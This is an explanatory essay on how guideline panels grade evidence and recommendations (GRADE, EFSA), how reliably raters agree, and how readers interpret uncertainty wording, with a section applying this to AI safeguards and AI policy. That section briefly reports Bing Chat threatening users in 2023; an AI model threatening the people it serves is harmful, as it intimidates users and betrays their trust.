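The strength of a recommendation is how confident a panel is that the good consequences of following it outweigh the bad. If the recommendation is strong, the panel expects nearly all informed people in the situation to make the same choice. If it is conditional, the panel expects most to follow it and a minority to decline, typically because their values and preferences differ, as *How to recognize a trustworthy clinical practice guideline* explains.

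Andrews, Schünemann and colleagues (2013), in *GRADE guidelines*, describe what panels weigh besides the certainty of the evidence:

- *Balance of effects.* Aspirin after a heart attack reduces deaths and has few side effects, which favours a strong recommendation. For people with atrial fibrillation and only a moderate risk of stroke, blood thinners prevent some strokes but cause almost as much harm through bleeding, so the recommendation should be conditional.
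- *Values.* In one survey, most patients would accept a 22% risk of serious bleeding to reduce their chance of a stroke by 8%, but a few would accept only a small risk. The more people disagree, the less likely it is that one choice suits nearly everyone.
- *Cost.* A year's supply of an expensive drug may cost as much as one nurse's salary in the United States and 20 nurses' salaries in China.
- *Feasibility.* Some health services cannot monitor patients on blood thinners, for example. This matters more for public policy than for one patient's decision.

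A panel with excellent evidence should still make a conditional recommendation if the benefits and harms are closely balanced. Weak evidence usually leads to a conditional recommendation too, because a panel that doubts whether a treatment works can rarely be confident that it does more good than harm.

Hormone replacement therapy shows what can go wrong when weak evidence leads to strong advice. In the 1990s, observational studies suggested that it protected women from heart disease after the menopause, and equally weak evidence suggested that it increased breast cancer. Doctors took panels' recommendations to be strong, and many urged their patients to take hormones. Randomised trials later contradicted the heart benefit, at least in women well past the menopause, while the cancer risk proved real. Andrews and colleagues argue that the evidence justified only a conditional recommendation,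 which would have left room for women wary of the risks to decline.

### The five situations

Andrews and colleagues accept a strong recommendation based on low or very low certainty evidence when the panel would have little to regret if later evidence proved the recommendation wrong. They describe five such situations.

| Situation | Example | Strong recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| A treatment may save lives in a life-threatening condition | Severe blastomycosis, a fungal infection | Use amphotericin, which may prevent more deaths than a less toxic drug |
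| The benefit is uncertain, but the harm or high cost is well established | Whole-body scans to look for cancer | Do not screen |
| Two treatments may work equally well, and one is clearly less harmful | An early stomach lymphoma linked to bacteria | Treat the bacteria before trying radiation or surgery |
| Two treatments work equally well, and one may be more harmful | Blood pressure drugs in pregnancy | Avoid the two types of drug that may cause harm |
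| The benefits are modest and well established, but catastrophic harm is possible | Testosterone for men with prostate cancer | Do not prescribe it |

The first two situations both involve an uncertain benefit and a known harm, but they lead to opposite advice because the danger of going without the intervention differs. A patient with severe blastomycosis is in obvious danger of dying, so nearly anyone would accept a toxic drug that might help. A healthy person who skips a scan is probably in no danger.

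For another life-threatening condition, H5N1 bird flu, a panel strongly recommended treating hospital patients with the antiviral drug oseltamivir, although it rated the evidence as very low quality. The evidence consisted of small case series, laboratory and animal research, and good studies of seasonal flu, which is a different disease. The panel made the recommendation strong partly because H5N1 is so severe, and it noted that treating occasional cases would not cost much.

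In the testosterone case, the treatment itself might cause the catastrophe. Good evidence shows that it improves muscle strength and bone density in men who lack the hormone, while weak evidence links it to prostate cancer. A man who goes without treatment gives up a moderate benefit, and he can start later if the link turns out to be false.

GRADE users describe this last situation in different ways. Andrews and colleagues require the benefits to be modest and the evidence for them to be good. A later thesis on World Health Organization (WHO) guidelines, Alexander's *Clinical Practice and Public Health Guidelines* (2015), allows the benefit to vary in size and the evidence for it to have any level of certainty. The narrower version is easier to defend, because refusing a treatment that might have a very large benefit could also be a serious mistake.

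### How often panels go further

The WHO made 456 recommendations using GRADE between 2007 and 2012. Of these, 289 were strong, and 160 of the strong ones were based on evidence of low or very low certainty, according to *World Health Organization recommendations are often strong based on low confidence* (2014). In a follow-up, *World Health Organization strong recommendations based on low-quality evidence*, Alexander, Brito and colleagues checked how many of the 160 fitted one of the five situations. In *The Endocrine Society Guidelines* (2013), Brito, Domecq and colleagues did the same for a society of hormone specialists. In *Discordant and inappropriate discordant recommendations in consensus and evidence based guidelines* (2021), Yao, Ahmed and colleagues examined American cardiology and oncology guidelines, which use their own rating systems.

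| Guidelines | Strong recommendations | With low or very low certainty | Fitting one of the five situations | Share outside all five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WHO | 289 | 160 | 25 | 84% |
| Endocrine Society | 206 | 121 | 35 | 71% |
| Cardiology | 715 | 232 | 26 | 89% |
| Oncology | 531 | 122 | 40 | 67% |

A strong recommendation outside the five situations is not always a mistake. Alexander and colleagues judged that in 33 of the WHO cases the evidence deserved a higher rating. Another 29 were good practice statements, which are so clearly sensible that formally rating the evidence would waste the panel's time. One example is promptly separating people with tuberculosis symptoms from other patients. That left 73 recommendations (46% of the 160) that should have been conditional. Brito and colleagues found no compelling explanation for 33 of the 121 Endocrine Society recommendations.

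Yao and colleagues did not look for good practice statements and counted all 206 cardiology and 82 oncology recommendations outside the five situations as inappropriate. One of their examples is advice to calculate a patient's individual risks before a heart valve procedure and discuss them with the patient. Few people would object to that, so their totals probably include many harmless cases. They compare the subset that panels had labelled evidence-based with the 73 and 33 from the earlier studies, which exclude good practice statements. The last column of the table is a fairer comparison because it includes everything outside the five situations for all four sets of guidelines.

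Panels differ in how readily they make strong recommendations on weak evidence. When certainty was low or very low, 53% of the WHO's recommendations were strong, compared with 8% of those in UpToDate, an online reference for doctors. In cardiology, Yao and colleagues found that 58% of recommendations on low-quality evidence were strong when the panel labelled them expert consensus, compared with 38% when it labelled them evidence-based. They suspect that the consensus label makes panels less disciplined.

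Panels may also have good reasons that they don't state. *Strong recommendations from low certainty evidence* covers eight national guidelines in which 64% of strong recommendations were based on weak evidence. Most of these recommendations fitted one of the five situations, but no panel said so in its guideline.

### The panels' reasons and the critics' reply

Alexander interviewed 11 panel chairs and two WHO officials about their recommendations. Several feared that governments would ignore conditional recommendations. One said a health ministry with a limited budget would discard the weak recommendations, and another thought a conditional one "isn't worth the paper it is written on". Some panels did not want to cast doubt on a long-established practice. Others argued that a cheap and harmless measure deserves strong support even if nobody has proved that it works.

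Sometimes the experts were more certain than their rating implied. One panel strongly recommended a preventive tuberculosis drug for children with HIV who had been exposed to the disease at home. It rated the evidence as low because no trials applied directly, although there were trials in adults. The reviewers thought those trials justified moderate certainty. If so, the panel should have raised its rating and kept the recommendation.

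The critics' main reply is that busy doctors take a strong recommendation as advice not to spend time discussing the choice. Yao and colleagues warn that patients may then receive treatments they would have refused if they had known how weak the evidence was. A strong recommendation can also discourage the trials that would settle the question.

The argument for strongly recommending cheap and harmless measures is better than the critics allow, but it depends on the measure being harmless. A WHO panel strongly recommended massaging the uterus to treat severe bleeding after childbirth. One interviewee defended this because massage costs nothing and causes little discomfort, but Alexander's review team objected that it might delay more effective treatment. The five situations also leave room for judgement. Because such bleeding can kill, another reviewer might have put the recommendation in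 the life-threatening category.

*Strong recommendations from low certainty evidence* reports that strong WHO recommendations lead to adoption more often than conditional ones, so panels' fear of being ignored has some basis. But a panel that calls a recommendation strong to avoid being ignored is using the label to persuade. If many panels do this, governments can no longer tell which recommendations the experts are confident about.

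### Precautionary safeguards for AI

AI developers have taken strong measures on weak evidence too. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that the model would substantially help people make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. In July 2025 OpenAI classified ChatGPT agent, a system that carries out tasks on a computer, as "High" capability in biology and chemistry and applied the safeguards for that level as a precaution. The company said it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe biological harm, its threshold for "High".

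A GRADE panel would probably compare these decisions about AI with the testosterone case, in which a product with known benefits might contribute to a catastrophe. The blastomycosis case is less similar, because doctors there know the patient is in danger and are unsure only how well the drug works. With AI, both the danger and the effect of the safeguards are uncertain.

The safeguards block or monitor some requests but leave most of the model's benefits intact. If the model turns out to be harmless, the developer has inconvenienced some legitimate biologists and spent money on monitoring, and it can relax the rules. If the model is dangerous and the developer did nothing, the harm may be irreversible. The laboratory trial of AI help for novices, which ended in August 2025, was too small to show whether the models of that period were harmless or dangerous. A strong recommendation for the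 safeguards therefore seems justified even with a very low certainty rating.

GRADE would also have made the decision easier to understand. OpenAI's "High" names a capability level, so a reader could think OpenAI had found that the system reached that level. A GRADE panel would have reported very low certainty about the capability and, separately, a strong recommendation for the safeguards.

However, being unable to rule out a harm is not enough by itself to justify a strong recommendation, because that is true of almost any harm nobody has studied. EFSA's experts would call such a result inconclusive. There should also be some evidence that the harm is plausible, as there is for testosterone. There is now such evidence for biology, since novices with AI did far better on computer tasks, although the laboratory trial found no clear effect.

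### Waiting for better evidence

Governments face the same choice with less control over the technology. The *International AI Safety Report* of January 2025, which experts wrote for governments, calls this the "evidence dilemma". If governments act early on limited evidence, their measures may prove unnecessary or ineffective, but if they wait for conclusive evidence, a risk may emerge too quickly for them to respond.

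Some researchers and politicians want strong evidence before governments commit to a policy. Governor Gavin Newsom appealed to empirical evidence when he vetoed California's AI safety bill SB 1047 in 2024. That year, *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy*, by seventeen researchers, argued that policymakers should pursue "highly committal" policy only for risks that meet a high standard of evidence.

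In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) reply that too high a standard of evidence makes evidence harder to get. Companies decide what to disclose. After Bing Chat threatened users in 2023, for example, Microsoft never published a report on what had gone wrong. Researchers also find it easier to study some harms than others, and a good safety record can mislead, as it did before the space shuttle Challenger exploded on its tenth flight. Tobacco and fossil fuel companies used calls for more research to delay regulation for years.

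That history is a reason to check who is asking for more evidence, but it does not show that the request is wrong in a particular case. Casper and colleagues make a better argument by distinguishing two kinds of rule. Substantive regulation limits what developers may do with their systems, much as a ban on an ingredient limits what a food company may sell. Process regulation governs how developers work, like a requirement to print nutrition facts. They accept that limited understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, but argue that it is a reason to adopt process rules, because these produce the missing evidence. Their fifteen proposals include registration of advanced models, incident reporting, independent risk assessments and whistleblower protection.

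The two sides therefore disagree less than they seem to, because the demand for strong evidence applies mainly to policies that are hard to reverse. Registration and incident reports easily pass the regret test, because if AI turns out to be safer than feared, some companies will merely have done unnecessary paperwork. Independent risk assessments cost more. Casper and colleagues answer that the major developers have already promised to take the most burdensome measures on the paper's list, but this is little evidence of the burden on smaller companies. Process rules can reveal small incidents and near misses, but they cannot show how often catastrophes happen before one has happened.

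### Can high stakes justify anything?

If weak evidence is enough when the stakes are catastrophic, someone could defend almost any measure by describing a large enough catastrophe. With about 8 billion people alive, a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone amounts to 8,000 expected deaths. A measure certain to kill 1,000 people would then be worthwhile if it removed the risk. But nobody can tell whether the chance of such an event is one in a million or one in a billion, and one in a billion would mean only 8 expected deaths.

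The regret test also limits which measures weak evidence can justify, because it applies to the measure as well as to the hazard. A permanent worldwide ban on training more capable models would certainly be expensive, could prevent medical advances that save many lives, and might fail if some countries ignored it. If the danger turned out to be small, people would have a great deal to regret. On weak evidence, a panel could at most make a conditional recommendation for such a ban, and someone who doubted that it would work could compare it with whole-body scans and recommend against it. A temporary pause while developers fix a known fault in their safeguards would be much easier to justify.

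A conditional recommendation means something different for a shared hazard than for a medical treatment, because a patient who declines a treatment mostly bears the consequences alone, while a developer who declines a safeguard exposes everyone else. If each company may choose, the least cautious one can determine the risk for all. The GRADE Handbook (box headed *Interpretation of GRADE Recommendations*) says that making policy from a conditional recommendation requires substantial debate among many stakeholders. For a shared hazard, that debate would have to end in one rule for all developers, even if a sizeable minority of informed people would have chosen another.

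## Do experts who use these scales agree, and are their ratings accurate?

Under GRADE, a panel's recommendation depends partly on its certainty rating, so it matters whether other raters would give the same rating and whether the rating is right. Raters who trained together can agree and still all be wrong. GRADE raters agree fairly well on simple evidence but often disagree when the evidence is complicated. Results rated "high" have held up better than the rest, but the three lower levels have been hard to tell apart by how well their results held up. Probabilities are easier to check than these ratings, but only for events that happen often enough.

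### Measuring agreement

Two raters will sometimes agree by luck. Kappa is a statistic that corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two raters sort 100 bodies of evidence into "low" and "moderate" and agree on 70. If each rates half of them low, they would agree on 50 by chance, so kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is (0.70 − 0.50) ÷ (1 − 0.50) = 0.40. If each rates 80 of them low, they would agree on 68 by chance, and kappa is only 0.06. Raters of evidence about AI hazards could easily resemble the second pair, putting most of it at the bottom of the scale and agreeing often without being able to tell better evidence from worse.

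A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Values of 0.41–0.60 are commonly called moderate agreement, and values of 0.61–0.80 substantial agreement.

The intraclass correlation treats the levels as numbers and estimates how much of the variation in ratings comes from differences between the bodies of evidence rather than between raters. If the levels are numbered from 1 (very low) to 4 (high), one rater might give three bodies of evidence 1, 2 and 3 while a more generous colleague gives them 2, 3 and 4. They never agree exactly, so kappa is −0.29. But they put the evidence in the same order, and the simplest form of the intraclass correlation is 0.60. Figures from studies that used different statistics are therefore only roughly comparable.

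### How far GRADE raters agree

In *The GRADE approach is reproducible in assessing the quality of evidence* (Mustafa, Santesso and colleagues, 2013), 25 people rated the evidence for 16 outcomes, first by general impression and then with GRADE. In *From the Trenches* (2012), Hartling, Fernandes and colleagues applied GRADE to three reviews from their own research centre, on a lung infection in infants, torn shoulder tendons and pain after hip fracture. *Reliability Testing of the AHRQ EPC Approach* (Berkman, Lohr and colleagues, 2012) found low agreement in exercises where reviewers used a version of GRADE adapted for a US health agency.

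| Study | Raters | Evidence | Agreement on the overall rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mustafa and colleagues | 10 students and 15 GRADE Working Group members | 16 outcomes | 0.66 (students), 0.72 (members) |
| Hartling and colleagues | Two for each review | 111 assessments in three reviews | Kappa of 0.44 and 0.18 in two reviews, 58% raw agreement in the other |
| Berkman and colleagues | 22 experienced reviewers | 10 exercises | 0.20 on an alternative to kappa |

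The best evidence that GRADE itself helps comes from Mustafa and colleagues, because the same people rated the same outcomes with and without it. When they rated by general impression, without GRADE, agreement was only 0.31 among the students and 0.27 among the working group members, so expertise alone did not make raters agree. Agreement improved with GRADE, though some of the improvement may have come from looking at the evidence a second time.

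The number of raters also affects these figures. Agreement rose to 0.74–0.80 with three raters and 0.79–0.84 with four, which is about what one would expect if each figure describes the average of several people's ratings. If one rater has a reliability of r, the average of k raters has a reliability of:

kr ÷ (1 + (k − 1)r)

The reliabilities of 0.66 and 0.72 for two raters imply a reliability of about 0.49 or 0.56 for a single rater. One person's rating therefore deserves less trust than the published figures suggest. Averaging improved reliability more than discussion did, since ratings that pairs settled by consensus were no more reliable.

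Training and simpler evidence probably explain much of the remaining gap. Mustafa's raters completed two training exercises, then rated evidence from quantitative syntheses. Six of Berkman's ten exercises mixed randomised trials with observational studies. Only one exercise came with a meta-analysis, a statistical pooling of the results, and agreement on that exercise was substantial.

Berkman's reviewers agreed well on whether randomised trials were biased (0.67) and whether they were direct (0.73). They agreed much less on precision (0.23) and on bias in observational studies (0.11). Agreement on these judgements did not predict agreement on the final rating, perhaps because the agency let review teams choose how to combine them. Pairs who discussed their answers reached agreement of only 0.24 on the final rating. Less experienced reviewers agreed with each other on that rating more often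 than experienced ones, although few of the differences between groups were statistically significant.

Hartling's raters also disagreed about precision, with a kappa of about 0.2 in all three reviews. They had no agreed threshold for an important effect in some fields, and often had no pooled estimate to compare with a threshold. They also disagreed about when to use the lowest level. Some thought that even one study deserved a "low" rating and kept "very low" for cases with no evidence. Much of the evidence on AI hazards will be near the bottom of the scale, so raters would need to agree beforehand on what the lowest level means.

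Hartling's pairs of raters always agreed on directness in two of the reviews. However, they mainly checked whether a study used a surrogate outcome and whether it compared the treatments head to head. They did not consider whether the results would apply to other people or settings, so we can infer little from their agreement about how well raters would agree on the directness of evidence from older AI models.

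Some disagreements are about close calls between neighbouring levels. *The Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation Reliability Study (the GRADERS)* (2012) describes these close calls as a challenge for a four-category scale. EFSA's experts can merge two neighbouring ranges when they cannot choose, but a GRADE rater has to pick one level.

Like the evidence that Berkman's reviewers had trouble rating, evidence about AI hazards combines different kinds of study that measure different things, and researchers can seldom pool the results. Agreement would probably be closer to 0.2 than to 0.7 unless the raters first agreed on their thresholds and on how to combine the separate judgements.

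### Rating by software

*AI-enabled GRADE* (Sousa-Pinto, Marques-Cruz and colleagues, 2026) describes GRADErater, an official tool that the GRADE Working Group is developing, which would apply fixed decision rules to each reason for changing a rating. The developers based the rules on official GRADE guidance and had GRADE experts validate them. They have built a first version and are evaluating its rules and interface before seeking the group's formal approval. They intend to add functions based on generative AI later, and one of their principles is that people will oversee the ratings.

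Berkman's reviewers often disagreed about how to combine judgements, and fixed rules would remove that kind of disagreement. But two people could still get different ratings if they entered different thresholds or different views of how biased a trial is. The rate of agreement between the software and human raters would also be hard to interpret, because if the raters agree with each other only moderately, software that closely matches one of them must often disagree with another. If a rating should reflect an informed person's overall judgement, as Gordon Guyatt argues, someone will still have to decide when to overrule the software.

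### Do highly rated results change less?

Researchers usually can't learn a treatment's true effect, so they check whether an estimate stays stable as new studies appear. In *Grades for quality of evidence were associated with distinct likelihoods*, Gartlehner, Sommer and colleagues (2015) asked 244 people who write or use reviews for the minimum likelihood that an estimate at each level of evidence quality would not change substantially. Their answers averaged 86% for high, 61% for moderate and 34% for low, with very low fixed in advance at 0%. Writers and users gave similar answers.

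Gartlehner, Dobrescu and Evans (2015), in *Assessing the Predictive Validity of Strength of Evidence Grades*, then tested those expectations. They took 50 bodies of evidence that Cochrane reviewers had rated high, each with more than eight trials, and reconstructed what reviewers would have known earlier, for instance after the first four or six trials. This produced 160 partial bodies of evidence. Two raters graded each one without seeing the final result, and their grades had an intraclass correlation of 0.56. An early estimate counted as stable if it was similar in size to the final one and had the same statistical significance.

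By the strictest definition of "similar", 12 of the 17 estimates rated high (71%) were stable, fewer than the 86% or more that people expected. Of the 24 rated very low, 13 (54%) were stable, although people expected at most 33%. Both percentages are imprecise because they come from so few estimates. Estimates rated moderate were about as stable as expected.

The researchers also calculated that if one estimate in a pair was stable and the other was not, the ratings would identify the stable one about 57% of the time (95% confidence interval 50% to 67%), compared with 50% for tossing a coin.

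The test probably made weak evidence look more reliable than it is. Every body of evidence in it eventually received a high rating, so many of the early low ratings may have reflected a shortage of trials, which later research fixed. Each early estimate was also part of the final one, which makes the two more similar. The sample included little evidence with lasting flaws, such as an outcome that nobody can measure directly, and evidence about AI hazards has many such flaws.

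A more recent study by Djulbegovic, Koletsi and colleagues, *High certainty evidence is stable and trustworthy*, avoided this selection. It examined 150 Cochrane reviews of randomised trials that reviewers later updated with new data. The table shows how often the result kept both its direction and its level of statistical significance.

| Original rating | Reviews | Result kept its direction and significance |
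|---|---|---|
| High | 29 | 93% |
| Moderate | 45 | 76% |
| Low | 48 | 65% |
| Very low | 28 | 75% |

A high rating was therefore informative, but the other three levels did not form a clear order. The number of limitations reviewers recorded was somewhat more informative. Results were unchanged in 75% of reviews with one limitation, 68% with two and 62% with three. This is another reason to publish the grounds for a rating beside it, especially for AI hazards, since most of the evidence would fall in the three levels that Djulbegovic and colleagues could not separate.

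Even the 93% should be treated with some caution. Judging by the typical gain in precision, new data made up only about a quarter of the updated evidence for results rated high, so large changes were unlikely. A stable estimate can also be wrong. If every trial of flight stockings used the same unvalidated swelling scale, the trials could produce consistent results for decades without measuring swelling properly.

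Weak evidence does not reliably err in one direction, so a low rating does not necessarily mean that the estimated effect is exaggerated. *High quality (certainty) evidence changes less often than low‐quality evidence* (Djulbegovic, Ahmed and colleagues, 2022) compared 207 original reviews with their updates. Low or very low ratings had about twice the odds of moving up to moderate or high as moderate or high ratings had of moving down. Whichever way the rating moved, the estimated effects were on average almost the same before and after, although the margins of error were wide.

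### Scoring probabilities

Experts are well calibrated if events happen as often as their probabilities imply. If they give a 10% probability to each of 200 events, about 20 should happen. The Brier score, a common way to score single forecasts, is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A 10% forecast scores 0.01 if the event does not happen and 0.81 if it does. A lower average over many forecasts is better.

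GRADE's levels have no percentages that can be scored this way. Gartlehner and colleagues could test the ratings for calibration only because their earlier survey had assigned them percentages. In the survey report, they recommend adding numerical predictions to the definitions of the levels once suitable data exist.

EFSA's ranges already have numbers, so anyone with enough settled cases could check them. Between 66 and 90 of every hundred conclusions that EFSA panels call "likely" should prove true, but it is difficult to find out which ones did. Further research could settle whether atypical scrapie is contagious, but the conclusion about gelatine has no end date and may never be tested if the EU keeps its restrictions.

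Checking the accuracy of the extreme ranges takes many cases. Suppose that panels were right only 95% of the time when they said "almost certain (99–100%)". There would still be a 36% chance that twenty such conclusions all turned out to be true. Showing with 95% confidence that the error rate was below 1% would take about 300 conclusions without a single mistake.

Agreement matters less for EFSA's probabilities than for GRADE's ratings. Benford and colleagues treat uncertainty as depending on who makes the assessment and when, so two panels can give different probabilities without either having made a mistake. Over many questions, though, one panel's probabilities would be more accurate than the other's.

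Some elicitation methods test the experts directly. In the method developed by the risk analyst Roger Cooke, experts also give ranges for quantities that the organisers can check. Experts whose ranges are narrow, and contain the true value about as often as they should, get more weight in the combined answer. Weights chosen this way will tend to perform well on the same questions, so a fairer test is cross-validation, in which the organisers set the weights using some of the questions and check the combined answers on the rest. Even if those answers are accurate, skill on the test questions may not carry over to the question that matters. The gap between the two is small if both concern the same food chemical, but very large if the test questions are about next year's AI models and the real one is about a catastrophe.

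### Rare events and forecasts about AI

Suppose one panel puts the yearly probability of an AI catastrophe at 0.1% and another at 2%. After ten years without a catastrophe, the record favours the first panel by a ratio of only 1.2 to 1, because both expected ten quiet years to be likely:

(0.999 ÷ 0.98)¹⁰ = 1.21

It would take about 156 quiet years for the ratio to reach 20 to 1. A single catastrophe would favour the second panel by 20 to 1 at once, but by then the score would be of little use. (The panels are invented, and the calculation assumes that the yearly probability stays constant, which is unlikely for AI.)

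Forecasts of more ordinary events are the only practical way to learn how good AI experts' judgement is, and some of these have been poor. The people whom Parry and colleagues surveyed overestimated by a factor of about five how many novices with AI would succeed in the laboratory trial. The UK's AI Security Institute made the opposite mistake in cybersecurity, where new models outpaced its estimates of how fast AI was improving. A panel could not correct for both mistakes by moving every estimate in the same direction. The first was largely about how hard laboratory work is for beginners and the second was about how fast models improve, and someone forecasting the harm from AI-assisted attacks has to judge both.

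Two cases are too few to establish a track record. Organisers could build one by asking the same experts for probabilities on dozens of questions that will be settled within a year, such as the results of planned uplift trials or the number of reported incidents, and publishing their accuracy scores. The scores would show which experts are badly overconfident about AI, so organisers could give them less weight. The scores would not show whether an expert who does well is right to put the probability of a catastrophe at 0.1% rather than 2%.

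## What do readers understand by the wording?

A panel can judge the evidence well and still mislead readers if they misunderstand its wording. EFSA requires panels to give numbers, while panels using GRADE choose from a set of standard phrases. Researchers have asked people which wordings they prefer more often than they have tested what people understand by them.

### EFSA's rules for authors

*Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* (Hart, Maxim and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes eight kinds of statement about uncertainty. The examples below are shortened from EFSA's tutorial for communicators.

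| Kind of statement | Example |
|---|---|
| Conclusion with no uncertainty stated | The toxin zearalenone in feed is a low health risk for sheep |
| Source of uncertainty | Data on exposure to the toxin are limited |
| Size or direction of uncertainty, in words or symbols | There is very high uncertainty about the exposure estimates |
| Inconclusive | Experts could not reach a conclusion for cattle because of a lack of data |
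| Precise probability | Experts are 50% certain that EU greenhouses contain 10,000 to 200,000 infested tulips |
| Approximate probability | Experts are 66–90% certain (likely) that a growing share of elderly and susceptible people has contributed to the rise in *Listeria* cases |
| Probability distribution | On average, 16 in 100 slaughtered dairy cows are pregnant, and experts are 98% certain that the figure is between 2 and 60 |
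| Two-dimensional distribution, for a quantity that varies between people and is also uncertain | Toddlers' intake of a pesticide exceeds the safe level on 10 in 10,000 days, and experts are 95% certain that the number is between 1 and 40 |

Hart and colleagues also sort readers into three levels by how much science they are likely to know. An entry-level text, such as the opening of a news story, gives the conclusion and how certain it is. An informed-level text adds the main evidence and the reasons for the uncertainty. The technical-level text is the scientific report.

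If a panel has stated a probability, communicators must give it as a number, with both ends if it is a range. They may add the word from EFSA's scale, but only after the number. EFSA's tutorial for assessors advises against attaching any word to a range that is not on the scale. The conclusion about atypical scrapie, "more likely (subjective probability range 50–66%)", puts the words before the numbers and attaches them to a range that is not on the scale.

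These rules exist because people interpret probability words very differently. In experiments with the IPCC's scale, readers' interpretations varied widely and overlapped from one term to the next. Giving readers the table of definitions helped only slightly, while printing the numbers beside each term helped more. When asked to put a number on low-probability terms, readers tended to choose one that was too high. In other experiments, though, people associated "unlikely" with outcomes that never happen. Readers therefore misunderstood the intended range of "unlikely" in both kinds of test, and a label with no number, such as "weakly plausible", would probably be no clearer.

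Whether the word or the number comes first also affects how readers interpret a probability. Hart and colleagues cite an experiment in which people who read "unlikely", either alone or followed by "20% chance", tended to pick outcomes at or beyond the extreme end of what was possible. When the number came first, their answers were spread fairly evenly around the correct one.

The severity of an event can also change how people read a probability word. In some experiments, people took the same term to mean a lower probability when the event was severe, and in others a higher one. An author who calls an AI catastrophe "unlikely" therefore can't predict whether its severity will lead readers to assume a higher or a lower probability.

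Other rules concern what a percentage refers to. Communicators should write that experts are "90% certain", because readers may take "90% probability" to mean how often something happens. They should also express the outcome as a frequency, for example that the panel is 90% certain that a virus will affect at most 3 in 10,000 sheep. The wording should make clear that the experts reached this figure together, since readers might otherwise think 90% of them agreed. In entry-level texts, communicators should state the more probable outcome, so a 5% probability of harm becomes 95% certainty that the harm will not occur.

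### What EFSA's audiences preferred

In 2016, Etienne and colleagues ran five focus groups for EFSA. The 39 participants included officials, campaigners, industry representatives and members of the public. EFSA followed up in 2017 with an online survey in six languages, which drew more than 1,900 responses.

In the survey, 96% of respondents considered information about uncertainty at least helpful, but they disagreed about its form. Among the public and the media, 45% found a numerical statement ("about an 80% chance") the most helpful, while 35% preferred one in words. In industry, 35% preferred the number and 46% the words.

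In the focus groups, five of the seven members of the public preferred the single figure with "about", two preferred words and none chose EFSA's probability range. Hart and colleagues nevertheless advise against "about 80%", because people disagree about how wide a range it implies. Their case is good, because readers can misunderstand the wording they prefer.

In focus groups, some members of the public misread the plus and minus signs in a table of uncertainties as cancelling each other out. Some campaigners wrongly thought that the uncertainties contradicted the conclusion that there was no health concern. Communicators must now make clear that the experts took the uncertainties into account before reaching their conclusion.

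Hart and colleagues acknowledge that both studies had weaknesses in design and conduct. Only 22 of the 39 focus-group participants completed the full questionnaire. The survey showed positive wordings before negative ones, which may partly explain why people ranked the positive ones higher. The mix of professions also differed between languages, so EFSA could not tell whether language or profession explained a preference.

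A more basic weakness is that the studies mainly recorded what people preferred and believed they understood. Similarly, in the wider literature, Hart and colleagues found only one study that explicitly asked participants what a forecast said, as opposed to what they thought after reading it. They also found a lack of research on probabilities that express experts' judgement, the kind EFSA uses.

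### GRADE's standard phrases

*GRADE guidelines 26* (Santesso, Glenton and colleagues, 2020) provides wording for describing a result in one sentence that combines the size of the effect with the certainty of the evidence. The table shows the wording for the largest and smallest effects, with X standing for the treatment.

| Certainty | Large reduction | Little or no effect |
|---|---|---|
| High | X results in a large reduction | X results in little to no difference |
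| Moderate | X probably results in a large reduction | X probably results in little to no difference |
| Low | X may result in a large reduction | X may result in little to no difference |
| Very low | The evidence is very uncertain | The evidence is very uncertain |

GRADE reviews can use "likely" instead of "probably", and "the evidence suggests" instead of "may". "Likely" means moderate certainty in a GRADE review but a probability of 66–90% in an EFSA opinion, so someone who reads both could easily confuse the two meanings.

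Authors choose the words for the size of an effect from the best estimate alone, because the width of the confidence interval has already affected the certainty rating. Suppose a treatment raises quality of life by 0.3 points, with a 95% confidence interval from a fall of 1.8 to a rise of 2.3, and patients would notice a change of 1 point. If the certainty is low, the standard wording is that the treatment "may have little to no effect". The interval includes both an important improvement and an important decline, but only the word "may" hints at this.

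Santesso and colleagues developed the phrases in workshops and then surveyed 110 people, 72% of whom worked on methods for reviews or guidelines. Respondents rated each phrase as unacceptable, acceptable or ideal. Some objected that "may" could be read as "may or may not". Santesso and colleagues had planned to revise any phrase that more than 40% rejected, but they kept "suggests" for low certainty even though 57% rated it unacceptable. Since most respondents were specialists and nobody tested their comprehension, the survey is poor evidence that the public understands the phrases.

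### Do readers notice the uncertainty?

Büchter, Betsch and colleagues (2019), in *Communicating Uncertainty From Limitations in Quality of Evidence to the Public*, noted that there was little quantitative research on how readers perceive uncertainty in health information. The most direct test of GRADE's wording is *Alternative Presentations of Overall and Statistical Uncertainty for Adults’ Understanding* (Holst, Woloshin and colleagues, 2025), which reports parallel trials in the United States and Norway and analyses answers from 995 people. Participants read a summary of a study on whether wearing glasses prevents covid-19. The summary described the uncertainty in GRADE's language, in plainer language or not at all, and it either included or left out a margin of error.

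Participants then said how sure one could be about the effect. The correct answer was "mixed but more unsure than sure", and the table shows how many chose it.

| Wording | US, no margin of error | US, with margin | Norway, no margin of error | Norway, with margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No description of uncertainty | 21% | 22% | 42% | 46% |
| GRADE language | 33% | 22% | 42% | 48% |
| Plain language | 37% | 28% | 53% | 37% |

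Across both countries, plain language multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 1.82 when the summary had no margin of error (95% confidence interval 1.16 to 2.88). The results were too uncertain to show whether GRADE's language helped. Adding a margin of error largely cancelled the benefit of plain language, because more readers then concluded the evidence was "very unsure". That counted as a wrong answer, although it is a less dangerous mistake than believing the evidence is strong. Only 27% of those who saw the margin of error interpreted it correctly.

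These trials used a single body of evidence, so they do not show whether readers can rank GRADE's phrases or even tell "probably" from "may". A reader who treats those two words as synonyms misses the difference between moderate and low certainty.

### What a label of low quality does

*The effects of quality of evidence communication on perception* (Schneider, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) reports two randomised trials with 2,140 American adults. Everyone saw a graphic in which eye protection reduced the chance of catching or passing on covid-19 from 16% to 5.5%. In the first trial, only the statement about the evidence differed, and it described the quality or certainty of the evidence as either high or low.

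People who saw "low" trusted the information 0.39 standard deviations less than people who saw "high". They also thought eye protection was less effective (0.27) and were less inclined to wear it (0.18). These effects are modest. Using "quality" rather than "certainty" in the label made no detectable difference to these answers, although participants reported finding "quality" slightly easier to understand.

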